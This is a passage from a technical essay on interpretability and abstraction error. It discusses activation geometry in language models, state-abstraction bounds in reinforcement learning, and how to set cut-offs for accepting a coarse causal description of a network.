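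The margin can also depend on the direction of an error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed early activations in six language models and measured the effect near the output. Small changes had little effect. The models were more sensitive to changes along directions for a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than along mixtures of two. The difference is small, since with their typical fitted exponent of 2.3, a change along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect.

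The days of the week provide a more direct test. In several language models, the average activations for the seven days form a circle in calendar order, and some researchers had interpreted the points in between as intermediate times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around this circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In a late layer, the change was smoother, probably because little computation remained to sharpen it. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a separate direction, from "early" to "late", changed it by one to two hours.

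Neighbouring days are 0.90 of the circle's radius apart, so under the margin condition, rounding to the nearest day tolerates a deviation of 0.45. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues measured a typical scatter of 0.65 among activations for the same day. Much of this came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting the shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. Rounding the raw activations in this plane would therefore often give the wrong day, even though the seven clusters are clear once the shift is removed.

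Rounding to a day would also discard information about the model's confidence. When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the activations moved 21–27% closer to the centre of the circle without turning towards the other day, so a seven-cell partition would group them with activations from prompts that clearly indicated one day.

Days of the week suit partitions because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters so far in a line. It found ten features whose activity varied smoothly with the count. Each responded to a range of counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. These responses have no obvious gaps where a partition could put its edges. Resetting therefore plausibly describes some categories, but there is little reason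 to assume it describes quantities.

### Partitions that are quick to compute

A partition can be useful even without gaps because it reduces the number of states to deal with. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) studies this for Markov decision processes. The action value $Q^*(s, a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally from then on. Ideally, states whose values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action would be merged into as few cells as possible, but finding the smallest such grouping is NP-hard in general.

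Abel's solution is to merge states only if they pass a transitive test. The algorithm checks every pair of states and merges their clusters whenever a pair passes. Because the test is transitive, all pairs in a merged cluster pass too, so the algorithm finds the smallest partition for that test in time proportional to the square of the number of states. If the test were a tolerance, the same algorithm could link states in a chain and put two states in one cluster even though they differ by more than the tolerance.

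In Abel's test, two states pass if, for every action, their values fall in the same bin of width $d$. Let $\pi$ be the best policy that treats all states in a cell alike, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. The loss of value from the starting state $s_0$ is then bounded by

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) \le \frac{2d\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, no state is worth more than 10, and the loss is at most $200d$. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires bins of width 0.0005, or 20,000 bins per action. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

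The bin edges are as arbitrary here as they were for the eleven activations. The guarantee's bound is the same wherever the edges lie, but the edges can increase the number of cells. For each action, an edge can split a group of similar states in two, so Abel's partition can have up to $2^{|A|}$ times as many cells as the smallest grouping, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This factor is 8 for three actions. If we binned a language model's 50,000 output probabilities in the same way, it would be $2^{50{,}000}$, and the guarantee would be worthless.

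Abel's experiments suggest that the benefits of grouping states come mainly from ignoring completely irrelevant details. In one task, an agent had to find a goal in a grid of rooms whose colour had no effect. Grouping states sped up learning, and with one standard learning method, grouping by exact equality helped too. In a larger grid without colours, grouping reduced about 200 states to about 150 but made almost no difference to learning.

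The bound also doesn't apply to an agent that learns from the cells alone. Abel describes three states in a row, with a large reward in the last one. The agent can't distinguish the first two states and tries left, right and stay in turn. It moves back and forth between the first two states, never reaches the third, and wrongly concludes that the third can't be reached.

### Accepting or rejecting a description

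A researcher who has measured an abstraction error still has to decide whether to use the causal model. Méloux and colleagues need cut-offs to compare metrics, even though their own metric is graded. After scaling all scores to between 0 and 1, they require a good metric to give a valid description at most 0.10 and an invalid one at least 0.15. They chose these numbers after seeing how known valid and invalid descriptions scored, so the cut-offs are suitable for judging metrics but don't show how much error is acceptable in a new application.

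The gap between the two numbers is useful because sampled scores are uncertain. If each test has an error between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 2,950 tests are enough to estimate the mean error within 0.025 with 95% confidence, and so to tell 0.10 from 0.15. With a single cut-off, no fixed number of tests would be enough for every model, because a model's true score can be arbitrarily close to the cut-off.

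A graded score shows differences between models that a pass-or-fail verdict would hide. In the benchmark's gas simulation, Méloux and colleagues compared the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the particles and the attraction between them. Both had errors below 0.06 at low density. As the density rose, the ideal gas law's error increased steadily, while the van der Waals equation's error stayed below 0.05 for much longer. At high density, both errors were close to 1. A cut-off would show only the density at which each equation stopped being acceptable.

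This loss is much easier to repair than the loss from a tolerance on pairs of activations:

| | Tolerance on every pair of activations | Cut-off on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Two effects with each other | One model's error with a fixed number |
| What it discards | The size of each difference in effect | How far the score is from the cut-off |
| What changes if we move it | Possibly the cells, and with them the whole model | Only the verdict |

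Chain-linking discards even the distinction between equivalent pairs and other pairs, as it did for the eleven activations. A cut-off on the final score avoids the transitivity problem because it compares each model with a fixed standard, not with other models. Anyone who disagrees with the cut-off can apply a different one to the same score. But an average score doesn't show where the errors are, and a researcher has to split the inputs to find them.

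Verdicts also can't replace scores in a chain of descriptions. Suppose the conditions for adding errors hold and two steps each have an error of 0.10, which is valid by the benchmark's standard. The combined description's error may be as high as 0.20, which is invalid. If the two errors are instead 0.02 and 0.03, the combined error is at most 0.05, but someone who knows only that both steps passed has to allow for 0.20.

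One can derive the cut-off for a particular use by comparing what the coarse model saves with the losses its errors cause. Suppose that using the model instead of the network saves an amount $B$ each time, and that an error of size $e$ causes a loss of $Ce$. If the tests are representative of that use, the model is worth using when its mean error is below $B/C$. A cut-off of 0.10 is right if an error of 1 causes a loss ten times what the model saves. If the loss is a hundred times the saving, the cut-off should be 0.01, so a model that scores 0.05 is acceptable for the first use but not the second.
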